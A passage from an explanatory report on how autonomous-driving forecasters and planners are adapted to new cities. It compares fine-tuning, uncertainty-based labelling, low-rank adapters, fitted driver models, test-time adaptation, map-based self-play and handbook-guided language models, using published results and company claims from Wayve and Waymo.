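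The effect could still be substantial. In the earlier car-following example, the wrong headway put the forecast off by about a metre after three seconds. Headway affects every car in a queue, unlike the Pittsburgh left, so it could raise the average error. But a trained forecaster is given the previous few seconds of movement, so if a car has been keeping a short gap, the forecaster can predict that it will continue to, whichever city its training data came from.

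UniTraj's comparison of Pittsburgh and Boston comes closest to setting an upper limit on the effect of driving habits. The two cities share a country, a driving side and a recording method. The Pittsburgh model's gap in Boston was 0.5, or 23% of the local model's score. Habits can account for no more than that here, unless other differences between the cities offset their effect. The Boston model's gap in Pittsburgh was 1.7, so habits could have a much larger effect there. Researchers could test this more precisely with the nuPlan recordings by comparing the two models only on matched left turns across oncoming traffic.

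## Adapting a model with data from the new city

An engineer with recordings from the new city can use them to adapt a model trained elsewhere instead of training a new one. Some methods need hundreds of hours of local driving, while others use only the last few seconds.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on recordings from the target city, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. Because it can already predict how cars brake and turn, it needs far fewer local examples than a model trained from scratch.

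Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, announced in March 2025 that it had adapted its model to the United States with 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. The trade site Automotive World reported the company's claim that the model had adjusted to American signs, right turns on red, freeway merging and left turns across oncoming traffic, and was "approaching UK-equivalent performance" in cities and on highways. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model passed significantly more tests as the local data grew from 10 hours to 500.

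These are company figures. Equal scores in the two countries would not show that the transfer gap had closed, because one country's roads may be easier. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve also claimed training on British, American and German data together improved driving in every region more than training on local data alone. Comparing against local training is the right kind of test, but the pooled model presumably also had more data.

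Wayve reported a similar result in Japan later that year. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) says that the model drove there on the first day without maps or re-engineering, and that its score on an internal company metric doubled within a month. According to EVMagz, local data made up 1% of the data for that first improvement and 2% for a global model that Wayve developed within three months. Even 1% can be a lot of driving, since 1% of a 50,000-hour training set would be 500 hours.

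According to EVMagz, Wayve claimed final gains of 150% in the United Kingdom, 190% in Germany, 210% in the United States and up to 275% in Japan. If these are increases over the same earlier model, the score rose to 3.75 times its old value in Japan and 2.5 times in the United Kingdom. Japanese recordings can hardly explain the UK gain, so other changes to the model probably helped everywhere. The gain specific to Japan may be closer to a factor of 1.5 (3.75/2.5).

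Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without city-specific fine-tuning, using a model trained on data from over 70 countries, according to a page about the company by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The number of cities is little evidence of how well the cars drove. Wang and colleagues conclude from Wayve's work that zero-shot transfer can succeed when a city is similar enough to the training data, but that places with distinctly different traffic patterns still require local demonstrations.

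### Choosing which examples to label

Researchers can check the effect of fine-tuning more easily on public data. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the Boston and Singapore scenes in nuScenes and two end-to-end networks, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, which plan a path directly from camera images. It also introduces a method of the same name that guides the fine-tuning and selects the local examples most worth labelling.

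RoCA stores 7,168 reference situations in 112 groups, each paired with a path that a vehicle took in recorded traffic. It assigns a new scene to one of the groups and predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a method that weights stored examples by their similarity to the new case:

predicted path = w̄ + k K⁻¹ (W − w̄)

uncertainty = k₀ − k K⁻¹ kᵀ + σ².

W contains the group's stored paths, and w̄ is their average. The list k contains the new scene's similarity to each stored situation, K contains the similarities among the stored situations, k₀ is the new scene's similarity to itself, and σ² is a small allowance for noise.

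Suppose a group had only one stored situation and similarity fell with distance d as e^(−d²/2). At a distance of 0.5, the similarity is 0.88 and the uncertainty, leaving out noise, is 1 − 0.88² = 0.22. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.98. Uncertainty is therefore highest for the scenes least like any stored situation, and RoCA selects those scenes for labelling.

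Training and adaptation also penalise the network for departing from the Gaussian process's prediction, with a smaller penalty where the uncertainty is high. When the new city has no labels, these predictions serve as the labels. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

| | VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston |
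|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.245 | 1.157 | 0.904 | 1.014 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 1.193 | 1.105 | 0.544 | 0.671 |
| RoCA in source training only | 1.178 | 1.006 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| RoCA, adapted without labels | 1.025 | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| RoCA, adapted with labels | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.511 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut SparseDrive's error in Singapore by 40% but VAD's by only 4%, so the benefit of local data depends heavily on the network. RoCA with labels had the lowest error in every column of the results table. RoCA without labels beat ordinary fine-tuning on VAD but not on SparseDrive. The unlabelled version learns from a Gaussian process trained in the source city, so it can make the network steadier in unfamiliar surroundings but can't teach it habits found only in the target city. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the target city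 alone, so the size of the remaining transfer gap is unknown.

Yasarla and colleagues then labelled only part of the target city's training data. These are SparseDrive's errors in Singapore, in metres, after training in Boston:

| Share of Singapore data with labels | 5% | 10% | 15% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, random examples | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.544 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most uncertain examples | 0.828 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.544 |
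| RoCA, random examples | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.492 |
| RoCA, most uncertain examples | 0.673 | 0.604 | 0.561 | 0.492 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% of the new city's data barely improved on the unadapted model's error of 0.904 metres. RoCA, trained on the most uncertain 15% of examples, came close to ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. Most of that improvement came from RoCA's training method, which lowered the error by 0.16 to 0.23 metres. Choosing uncertain examples instead of random ones lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.07 metres.

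The amounts of data are much smaller than Wayve's 500 hours. *CityGen* reports 12,435 Singapore training samples in nuScenes, which has two labelled frames per second, so the full set covers less than two hours of driving and 15% of it covers about 16 minutes. The method reduces labelling but not driving, because the vehicle had to record the full set before anyone could pick out the uncertain frames.

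RoCA's selection may also miss the examples that matter most for learning local habits. Its uncertainty formula does not include the stored paths W and depends only on how unfamiliar the scene is. If Singapore drivers responded differently to a scene that looked just like one in Boston, the uncertainty would be low and RoCA would not select the scene. This kind of selection finds covariate shift but not conditional shift. To find conditional shift, engineers could look for scenes where the source model was confident but wrong, though they would need to know what the road users did next.

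### Updating a small part of the network

A network with millions of weights can memorise a small local dataset without learning anything general about the city. Engineers can reduce this risk by changing only a few weights. Two proposals from 2022 applied this approach to behaviour forecasters.

Ivanovic and colleagues used adaptive meta-learning, keeping most of the forecaster fixed and adding a layer that updates by Bayesian regression as local examples arrive. Training on several places gives the layer an estimate of how much places differ, which determines how quickly it adjusts to new data.

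A single number shows how this works. Suppose the average time headway across the training cities is 1.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds between cities, while drivers within a city vary by 0.5 seconds. After n drivers in a new city, the weight on the local average is

n / (n + 0.5²/0.2²) = n / (n + 6.25).

If the local drivers average 1.2 seconds, the estimate is 1.35 seconds after observing six drivers and 1.22 after a hundred. A model trained in only one city could not set the weight given to local data, because it would have no evidence of how much cities differ.

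Kothari and colleagues used low-rank adapters to capture differences in motion style. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are narrow tables and only they change during adaptation. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. If B and A are 8 columns and 8 rows wide, they have 4,096 weights between them, one-sixteenth as many. The method assumes that the change from one place to another is simple enough for such a small correction. That is plausible for shorter headways or slower walking, but less so for a move to the other side of the road.

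### Fitting a small driver model

The smallest models of local driving have only a few parameters. Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, fitted the five parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model to recordings from each of the four cities in nuPlan. They simulated the recorded traffic with many combinations of values and kept the one that put the simulated vehicles closest to the real vehicles' recorded positions.

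The best desired speed was 10 m/s in every city, but the other four values differed between cities. The last column below gives the result of the steady-following formula from the section on driving habits.

| | Minimum gap | Time headway | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Implied gap at 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cities together | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 8.8 m |
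| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 8.8 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 3.6 m |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 10.3 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh, partly because the recorded minimum gaps were smaller in Boston. But their fitted parameters give longer gaps in Boston at any speed above 1 m/s, and almost twice as long at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The recorded minimum gaps may come mostly from cars queuing at lights. Different combinations of parameters can also produce similar movements, so a single fitted value is weak evidence of a driving habit. Roads probably affect the fit too, since Las Vegas has many pick-up and drop-off areas and some junctions with eight lanes in each direction.

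A planner called AdaptiveDriver uses the fitted models. An earlier planner, PDM-C, proposes several paths for the car, simulates each one and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. In its simulations, all other vehicles keep a constant speed. In AdaptiveDriver, the simulated vehicles follow the fitted driver model, so a car behind slows down if the planner's car merges in front of it.

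A network chooses the parameters based on the map and the last two seconds of movement by nearby vehicles. One version chooses among the four sets fitted by city, and the other among 16 sets that the researchers made by fitting each recording separately and grouping similar results. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 from a simulator where other vehicles react.

| | PDM-C | City fits | 16 sets | 16 sets, city left out of training |
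|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 90.59 | 91.94 | 92.42 | 92.02 |
| Boston | 94.45 | 96.21 | 96.44 | 96.23 |
| Singapore | 94.15 | 95.29 | 95.30 | 95.12 |
| Las Vegas | 95.21 | 97.08 | 97.25 | 97.21 |

Fitting the model to each city raised the score by 1.1 to 1.9 points, and the 16 sets added at most another half point. Leaving a city out of training lowered the score by no more than 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues write that calibrating the method in a new city still requires recorded trajectories, but in these four cities two seconds of observation did almost as well. Similar ways of driving seem to occur in different cities, and pedestrians in Saarbrücken and Tokyo also fell into similar groups.

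The comparison does not show how much fitting parameters to each city contributed, because AdaptiveDriver differs from PDM-C both in having simulated vehicles that react and in varying their parameters. A version with reacting vehicles and one set of parameters for all cities would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include one. The simulator is also a poor test of local habits, because its vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model with fixed parameters. Even a planner that had learned Pittsburgh's driving habits perfectly would gain little from them in this simulator.

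When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, the planners fitted to each city scored lower than PDM-C in Pittsburgh (91.48 against 92.94) and higher in the other three cities. Recorded vehicles have local habits but cannot respond to the planner, so this is also not a full test.

### Adapting while driving

In test-time adaptation, a network updates some of its weights during the drive, without labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two sources of feedback.

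One penalty depends on the network's confidence in what it detects. If the network gives an object a probability q, the penalty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.9. Lowering the penalty pushes q towards 0 or 1, but doesn't necessarily make the network more accurate.

The other is the car's own movement. The method compares the position the network planned a moment ago with the car's actual position now, and adds the squared distance between them to the penalty. If the human driver brakes harder for a waiting pedestrian than a Boston-trained network planned, the car ends up behind the planned position, and the update shifts later plans toward harder braking.

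To keep the network stable, Fang and colleagues changed only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million weights (about 0.009%), all in layers that rescale the network's internal signals. They give the average share across their models as 0.11%, but their parameter counts give about 0.011%. After each update, if a weight is more than 0.005 from a moving average of its recent values, the method moves it back to that limit. It then cancels the update if it did not bring the earlier plan closer to the car's actual position. This takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

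One study trained SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. In Boston, its average path error was 0.61 metres and its collision rate was 0.01%.

| | Path error before | Path error after | Share of the rise recovered | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 10% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 36% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
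| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The share recovered is the fall in error divided by the difference between the Singapore and Boston errors. In One-North, that is (1.06 − 0.90)/(1.06 − 0.61), or 36%. This treats the Boston score as the best the network could do in Singapore, but a model trained in Singapore might score better or worse than 0.61 there. The spread among the three districts shows how much a result for Singapore can depend on the streets chosen.

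Adaptation removed 5% to 15% of the original error, compared with the 40% that fine-tuning with labels removed in Yasarla and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough, because Yasarla and colleagues measured a lower starting error, 0.90 metres, for a small version of the same network across all of Singapore. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the new city, since the method also reduced errors on ordinary nuScenes images by about 2%, averaged over five networks.

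The collision rate fell more in scenes where road users interacted strongly, from 1.15% to 0.29%. But these scenes made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so the change may be due to only a few collisions.

The test is limited in what it can show about automated cars because the feedback came from a human driver. The researchers replayed recordings, so the car's actual movement reflected the choices of a driver in Singapore. When the network itself drives, the car largely follows the network's plan, so comparing the plan with the car's movement mostly confirms the plan. The method would suit a human-driven car that collects data, or one where a person often takes over.

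Fang and colleagues tested five other networks in closed loop, on ten simulated routes with noisy camera images. Driving scores rose for all five after adaptation, and one network collided on four routes instead of seven. Where they had tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation. The test also changed the image quality, not the city.

The method also cannot build up knowledge of a city, because the researchers reset the weights after each scene, which lasts 20 seconds in nuScenes. Feedback from the car's own path gives little information about what pedestrians and other drivers will do, except through the human driver's reactions to them.

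### Forgetting, unrepresentative data and bad habits

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces error on the new recordings but does nothing to preserve accuracy in the source city. A Boston model fine-tuned in Singapore might predict paths too far to the left when used in Boston again. Yasarla and colleagues tested their adapted networks only in the new city, so they did not measure how much accuracy the networks lost in the source city.

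Engineers usually protect a model's performance in the source cities by keeping recordings from those cities in the training mix. Wayve reports gains in Britain from its global model, which suggests that this can work, although the figure is the company's own. Another option is to use low-rank adapters, with a separate pair of matrices, B and A, for each city. Engineers can remove these matrices to get the original model back exactly. City-specific adapters suit robotaxis that stay in one city better than private cars, which may cross a border.

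Small updates can add up when a car adapts continuously. In Fang and colleagues' method, each weight stays within 0.005 of a moving average, but the average moves a fifth of the way towards the weight's new value at every frame. A weight pushed steadily in one direction could therefore shift by 0.001 per frame. At two frames per second, that is 0.04 in a 20-second scene but 7.2 in an hour, which is enough to ruin a scaling factor that starts near 1. Resetting the weights prevents this but discards what the network has learned by adapting.

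Local data may also come from an unusual week. Suppose drivers in a city yield to pedestrians 40% of the time over a year, but 55% of the time during a school holiday, when traffic is light. Recording 2,000 encounters that week would give an estimate of 55% with a margin of error of about 2 points. A model fine-tuned on them would predict the wrong rate with little uncertainty. Bayesian updating would not help much, because the local data would outweigh what the model learned elsewhere. Spreading the same recording hours over several months, and testing on weeks left out of training, would expose the problem. Wayve's eight weeks in the United States would be long enough to average out one unusual week, but not seasonal differences.

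Selecting the most uncertain examples makes the data unrepresentative, so a crossing predictor fine-tuned on them may be as badly calibrated as one trained on hand-picked clips. Engineers could recalibrate it with a small random sample of local recordings, kept separate from the selected ones.

The local data will also contain bad driving. A prediction model should learn it, because a model that assumes everyone obeys the law will predict badly where many people don't. But a planner trained to imitate human drivers will learn to drive that way too. At the Tehran crossing where 20% of drivers gave way, a planner that copied them would fail to give way to four in five waiting pedestrians. This is hard to avoid in end-to-end networks, because fine-tuning on local recordings trains the network to predict other people's driving and to imitate it at the same time.

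Vasudevan and colleagues' planner predicts how local drivers behave without imitating them. It uses the half-second headway fitted to Pittsburgh data, which is short enough for a driver to be fined in Germany, only to predict what other cars will do. It scores its own candidate paths for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort. Engineers who fine-tune an end-to-end network could get part of the same protection by removing illegal or dangerous manoeuvres from the paths it learns to copy, while keeping them in the recordings of other road users.

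## Adapting a model without driving data from the new city

Wayve took eight weeks to collect 500 hours of driving data in the US. A company can often get a city's lane-level map, speed limits and traffic code before it has any vehicles there. Researchers have used the map to train a model in a simulated copy of the city, and the traffic code to correct a model's plans. A company can also train a model on data from so many countries that the new city probably resembles one of them.

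### Practising on the city's map

Wang and colleagues test their method, NOMAD, mainly by adapting a driving policy (the network that determines how a vehicle moves) from Boston to Singapore.

1. **Imitation.** The policy learns to copy human drivers from 3,200 recorded Boston scenes of nine seconds each, about eight hours in total. Ten times a second, it takes in the road and vehicles within 100 metres and chooses how far to move and turn.
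2. **Simulation.** Software takes 3,200 segments of Singapore's map and places vehicles on the lanes. The city's traffic density determines how many there are, and the speed limit determines roughly how fast they start. Each moving vehicle gets a goal further along the road. Eight random versions of each segment make 25,600 scenes.
3. **Self-play.** Copies of the policy control all the moving vehicles. A vehicle earns +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 each for a collision or for leaving the road. The copies share one network, so each learns from what happens to the others.

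The reward doesn't depend on whether the vehicle drives like a person. To keep the driving human-like, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the Boston policy. Training maximises

J = J_reward − 0.08 × average of D_KL(π⁰ ‖ π),

where J_reward is a standard reinforcement-learning objective that favours actions leading to more reward than expected. π⁰ is the Boston policy and π is the adapted one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their choices differ in the same situation:

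D_KL(π⁰ ‖ π) = Σₐ π⁰(a) × ln[π⁰(a) / π(a)],

where the sum covers every possible action a. Suppose that on a narrow road the Boston policy would steer right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. If the adapted policy reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76, and the penalty is 0.14. If it steers right only 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.31. A collision costs 0.75, so avoiding one is usually worth the change, although the comparison is rough because training rescales the rewards.

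When two ways of driving earn the same reward, the penalty favours the Boston one. The adapted policy therefore tends to keep driving as it did in Boston unless that lowers its reward on Singapore's roads.

### Where the improvement came from

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on 800 other Singapore scenes, with each policy controlling all the moving vehicles. NOMAD produces a range of policies, because longer training raises success but eventually lowers realism.

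| Policy | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated Boston drivers | 42% | 0.679 |
| Imitated Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human movements | 88% | 0.806 |

The recorded drivers miss some goals because the simulator rounds their movements to fixed steps, so NOMAD's higher success rate does not mean it drives better than people.

Measured against the policy that imitated Singapore drivers, the transfer gap is 13 percentage points. NOMAD gained about 50 points, so much of its improvement came from fixing weaknesses that had little to do with the change of city. Even in Boston, the original policy reached its goal only 56% of the time. But practice in Boston was not enough. The policy that Wang and colleagues trained by self-play there did better in Singapore than the unadapted policy but much worse than NOMAD.

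In most of the failures that NOMAD removed, the vehicle had left the road. Such failures fell from 36% of scenes to 0.9%. Scenes in which the vehicle only ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. Collisions were already rare, and fell from 3.9% of scenes to 0.7%.

The human-like movement came from the Boston policy. Agents trained from scratch in Singapore without the penalty reached their goals 99% of the time, but their realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70.

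Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes, first by imitation and then by self-play that combined them with the generated scenes. It did modestly better than NOMAD, by a much smaller margin than NOMAD's over the unadapted policy. But the recordings total about eight hours, while Wayve's American data was about 60 times as large, and a larger set could widen the lead.

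### How much the map explains

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support NOMAD's premise that the map determines much of how driving should differ between cities. Their realism score combines measures of movement (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as the distance to other vehicles) and map use (such as the distance to the road's edge). During adaptation, the map score rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, the interaction score stayed roughly the same, and the movement score fell from 0.51 to 0.42. All the gain in realism came from fitting the roads better, and the policy did not become more like Singapore drivers in how it dealt with other vehicles.

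Which side of the road people drive on explains little of the transfer gap. Mirroring Singapore's map so that traffic kept to the right raised the Boston policy's success rate only from 42% to 44%. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where everyone drives on the right, so road shape, lane width and traffic density are likelier causes.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that road knowledge matters even within one city for planners that work directly from sensor data. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings in nuPlan's four cities. In its standard version, 89.6% of test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a second version that keeps training and test places apart, then compared planners trained on each version on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither training set included those scenes, but the standard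 one often included other drives through the same places.

The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, in places they had not seen in training. A simple model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The planners lost points mainly by leaving the road and coming too close to other objects. Test and training places were in the same four cities, so differences in local habits can hardly explain the drop. The planners had memorised streets, and some predicted roads that were hidden from their cameras.

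The finding supports giving a model the map, because it then doesn't need to memorise the streets. It also matters for NOMAD's test, because all the Singapore scenes in nuPlan come from one district, One-North, so NOMAD was trained on the same road network that Wang and colleagues tested it on. That is fair for a company that can simulate every street before driving there. A test in another district, such as Queenstown, would show whether the policy learned to drive in Singapore more generally or only in One-North.

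The premise is also about how a vehicle should drive, but a forecasting model has to predict how other people actually drive, and the map is much weaker evidence of that.

### Habits that self-play can't find

Copies of one policy can settle on a convention that local people don't share. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this with simulated drivers who learned to keep left or right by chance. NOMAD avoids the problem of which side to drive on because the map gives the direction of every lane. But the map doesn't show who goes first when two cars merge, and the copies can reach their goals under either custom.

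Wang and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they paired policies from five separate training runs, which did as well together as copies from the same run. But all the runs began with imitation of Boston drivers, so the policies could share a Boston convention and still do well together. In the second, the other vehicles replayed the movements of recorded Singapore drivers. Success fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to merges and yields that rely on the other vehicle cooperating. Recorded vehicles can't cooperate, so the drop may be due as much to the replay as to how people drive in Singapore. NOMAD still did far better than the unadapted policy.

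Neither check involved much negotiation, since the median test scene had three vehicles. The median practice scene had four, but the typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recordings, so the copies had few interactions from which to develop any custom for sharing the road.

Wang and colleagues used human recordings for more than evaluation. They estimated traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic, and because their map data had no speed limits, they used the fastest starting speed recorded on each segment instead. If Singapore drivers usually exceed the limit, the simulator would have reflected that. A company using posted limits would lose that information. Moderate errors in traffic density made almost no difference to the results, but large ones lowered the success rate.

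| Local habit | Could NOMAD recover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping left | Yes | The map gives the direction of each lane |
| Steering carefully in narrow lanes | Yes | Leaving the road costs 0.75 |
| Usual speeds | Partly | Speed limits set only the starting speeds |
| Time headway | No | Any gap that avoids a collision earns the same reward |
| Order of merging | No | Both orders can bring everyone to their goals |
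| Yielding to pedestrians | No | The generated scenes contain only vehicles |

The reward also slightly favours faster driving. Reaching a goal one second later is worth about 10% less in training, so where training does change a Boston habit, the policy may become faster than Singapore drivers rather than more like them.

A few local observations might supply some of the missing information about how people behave in the new city. Lerer and Peysakhovich add a term to self-play that rewards the policy for matching recorded actions of the local group. NOMAD's penalty instead pulls the policy towards the behaviour of people in the old city. They tested their method in a game where two players could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. In 40 training runs, ordinary self-play never led the players to hunt together, because hunting gains a player nothing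 unless the partner hunts too. When training included moderate amounts of data from players who did hunt, the players often learned to hunt together.

Some driving customs may be hard to find for the same reason. Slowing down on a main road to let someone in helps only if the other driver takes the opening. However, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the local group follows one stable convention, whereas on most streets only some drivers yield. Wang and colleagues tried either no local recordings or 3,200, so it isn't clear how much a few dozen merges filmed from the roadside would add to NOMAD.

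### Reading the traffic code

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, use a language model to correct a driving plan that would break local law. Their system, LLaDA, takes as text the plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene, and anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, software finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs.

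LLaDA's answer for a San Francisco driver who plans to turn right on red in New York is not to turn unless a sign permits it. Its answer for a Californian on a German motorway with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind is to move to the right. Li and colleagues themselves note that it is not standard in Germany for everyone to pull over to the right. In slow traffic, German drivers in the left lane move left, which opens a corridor between the lanes.

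The test on recorded driving showed very small gains. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Driver, a planner based on a language model, on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested it in Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, its average path error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. They give no margin of error, and they don't compare it with a planner trained in Boston, so the transfer gap is unknown. The small effect isn't surprising, since most recorded driving is lane-following, where the two cities' handbooks rarely require different paths.

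Li and colleagues also showed 24 people eight of LLaDA's instructions with the relevant law. About 83% of the answers rated the instructions very or extremely helpful, and 70% judged that they strictly followed the law. In 200 further examples with stop signs, red lights, heavy rain or pedestrians, none of the instructions was dangerous. However, LLaDA was too slow to run while driving, and it depends on an accurate description of the scene. Newer language models probably describe scenes better than the GPT-4V model they used.

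Even a faster and more accurate system would miss driving habits that are not in the traffic code. For example, an automated car might be waiting at a red light opposite a driver who is about to make a Pittsburgh left, turning before the oncoming cars set off. The handbook gives the automated car priority, so LLaDA would have the planner go on green, which is legally correct but would put the two cars on course to collide.

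A language model's training data may include descriptions of the Pittsburgh left, so a prompt that asks about local customs as well as laws could alert the planner that a driver might make the turn. The model wouldn't provide the share of drivers at that junction who make it, which the planner needs to decide how long to wait.

Written rules are more useful for reading signs and markings. When Ma and colleagues tested a vision-language model on Japanese scenes, adding the relevant rule to the prompt helped a great deal. LLaDA and NOMAD could also be combined, because a handbook contains rules that NOMAD's reward omits, such as the ban on turning right on red.

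### Training on many countries

If a model is trained on data from many countries, that data may already include driving like the new city's. The model then has to infer which kind of place it is in. Suppose half of its training data comes from a country where 90% of drivers yield to pedestrians and half from one where 20% do. In a new city, with no other clues, its best forecast is a 55% chance that a driver will yield, the average of the two. If one driver passes a waiting pedestrian without stopping, the chance that the city is like the first country becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, by Bayes' theorem, and the forecast falls to 28%. After a second such driver, it falls to 21%.

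This works well if the new city resembles one of the two countries. If 50% of its drivers yield, neither country fits, and after many observations the forecast settles near 20% because the second country fits better than the first. If a forecaster's input covers only the last few seconds, it may not include any earlier drivers, and the forecast would stay near 55%.

NVIDIA has released one of the largest open collections for this purpose, with 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Its 310,895 clips each last 20 seconds and include video from several cameras and lidar (laser distance measurements). The collection averages about 40 minutes per city, which is enough to show what the streets look like but very little for measuring how often drivers yield.

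The choice of countries matters more than their number. When NVIDIA announced the driving data, it planned to cover the United States and 24 European countries. The released data also covers 25 countries, so it probably contains little or nothing from Asia, Africa or Latin America. It might resemble traffic in Lisbon, but a model trained on it would have few examples of the rolling crossings common in Tehran and India.

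*CROWD* (2026) is a collection of continuous dashboard-camera video from cities around the world. Continuous video includes pedestrians who waited and never crossed, whom hand-picked clips tend to leave out. But a single dashboard camera doesn't measure distances directly, so researchers would have to estimate the gaps in traffic from the images.

The strongest claims that this approach works without local data come from companies, including Wayve, and independent tests are few and narrow. UniTraj's pooled training improved forecasts, but 14 of its 15 cities are American. In *ScenePilot-4K*, vision-language models trained in countries that drive on the right planned worse in countries that drive on the left. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) tested a model trained on nuPlan with scenes from Argoverse 2. It measured whether the model's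 prediction error identifies complex scenes, not how well the model drives, and nearly all the cities are American.

Poh and colleagues held out a whole city, which is closer to a real test of transfer. They trained two planners on nuPlan's other three cities and tested them in Pittsburgh, where both scored about 11 points lower than versions also trained on Pittsburgh. In the other three cities, they scored less than a point lower. Much of the Pittsburgh gap may come from the comparison versions memorizing particular streets, because in the earlier experiment, training on the same Pittsburgh locations improved scores by a similar amount (13 points for one planner and 9 for the other).

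Löwens and colleagues had run the same kind of test with a different planner and found no loss of performance in Pittsburgh. Their test included artificially re-rendered scenes in which the car had left its recorded path, and Poh and colleagues suggest that remembering a place helps less in such scenes. Neither study included a new country.

NVIDIA's data could support a better test. Researchers could train one model on 24 of the countries and another on all 25, using the same total hours of data, and compare them in the country missing from the first model's training data. Repeating this for each country would show whether the transfer gap is smaller for countries with close neighbours in the training data. It would not show how well the models perform outside Europe and the United States.

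## How robotaxi companies enter a new city

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives. A company entering a new city usually maps the streets first, with people driving its cars while the sensors record. The software then takes over the driving, with a safety driver ready to intervene. Employees often ride before the public does, and the company removes the safety driver only when it and the regulators think the software can drive without one.

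Waymo and Wayve went through parts of this sequence in London in 2025 and 2026. Waymo had built its service in American cities, where people drive on the right, so London is a transfer to a new country. For Wayve, which is British, it is close to a home test.

### Waymo's manual and supervised driving

Waymo said in late 2025 that it would start testing cars in London within weeks, with a person behind the wheel, according to Castanet's *Waymo plans to bring its driverless taxis to London in 2026* (2025). By January 2026, people had been driving the cars by hand for about two months, and the fleet had 24 cars. Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, said the cars were learning the city's nuances, such as zebra crossings. These crossings have flashing yellow beacons and usually no traffic lights, so drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first by eye contact,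 according to Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout*.

At a zebra crossing, the planner needs the British rule on giving way, which an engineer can read in the Highway Code. The forecaster needs an estimate of how often Londoners step out before a car has slowed, which isn't in any rulebook. Waymo did not say which of the two it meant, or how it would judge whether the cars had learned it.

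Two months of driving could supply plenty of data. If all 24 cars had driven eight hours a day for 40 days, they would have recorded 7,680 hours, about 15 times as many as Wayve used to adapt its model to the United States.

The cars may have affected the behaviour they recorded, though. Eastern Eye reports that Waymo's Jaguars are left-hand drive, so in London the driver sits on the kerb side, where pedestrians expect a passenger. Someone at a zebra crossing who looks for eye contact at the usual driver's seat will not find the driver there. If pedestrians also behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel, the forecaster will face a conditional shift when driverless service begins, even though the city hasn't changed.

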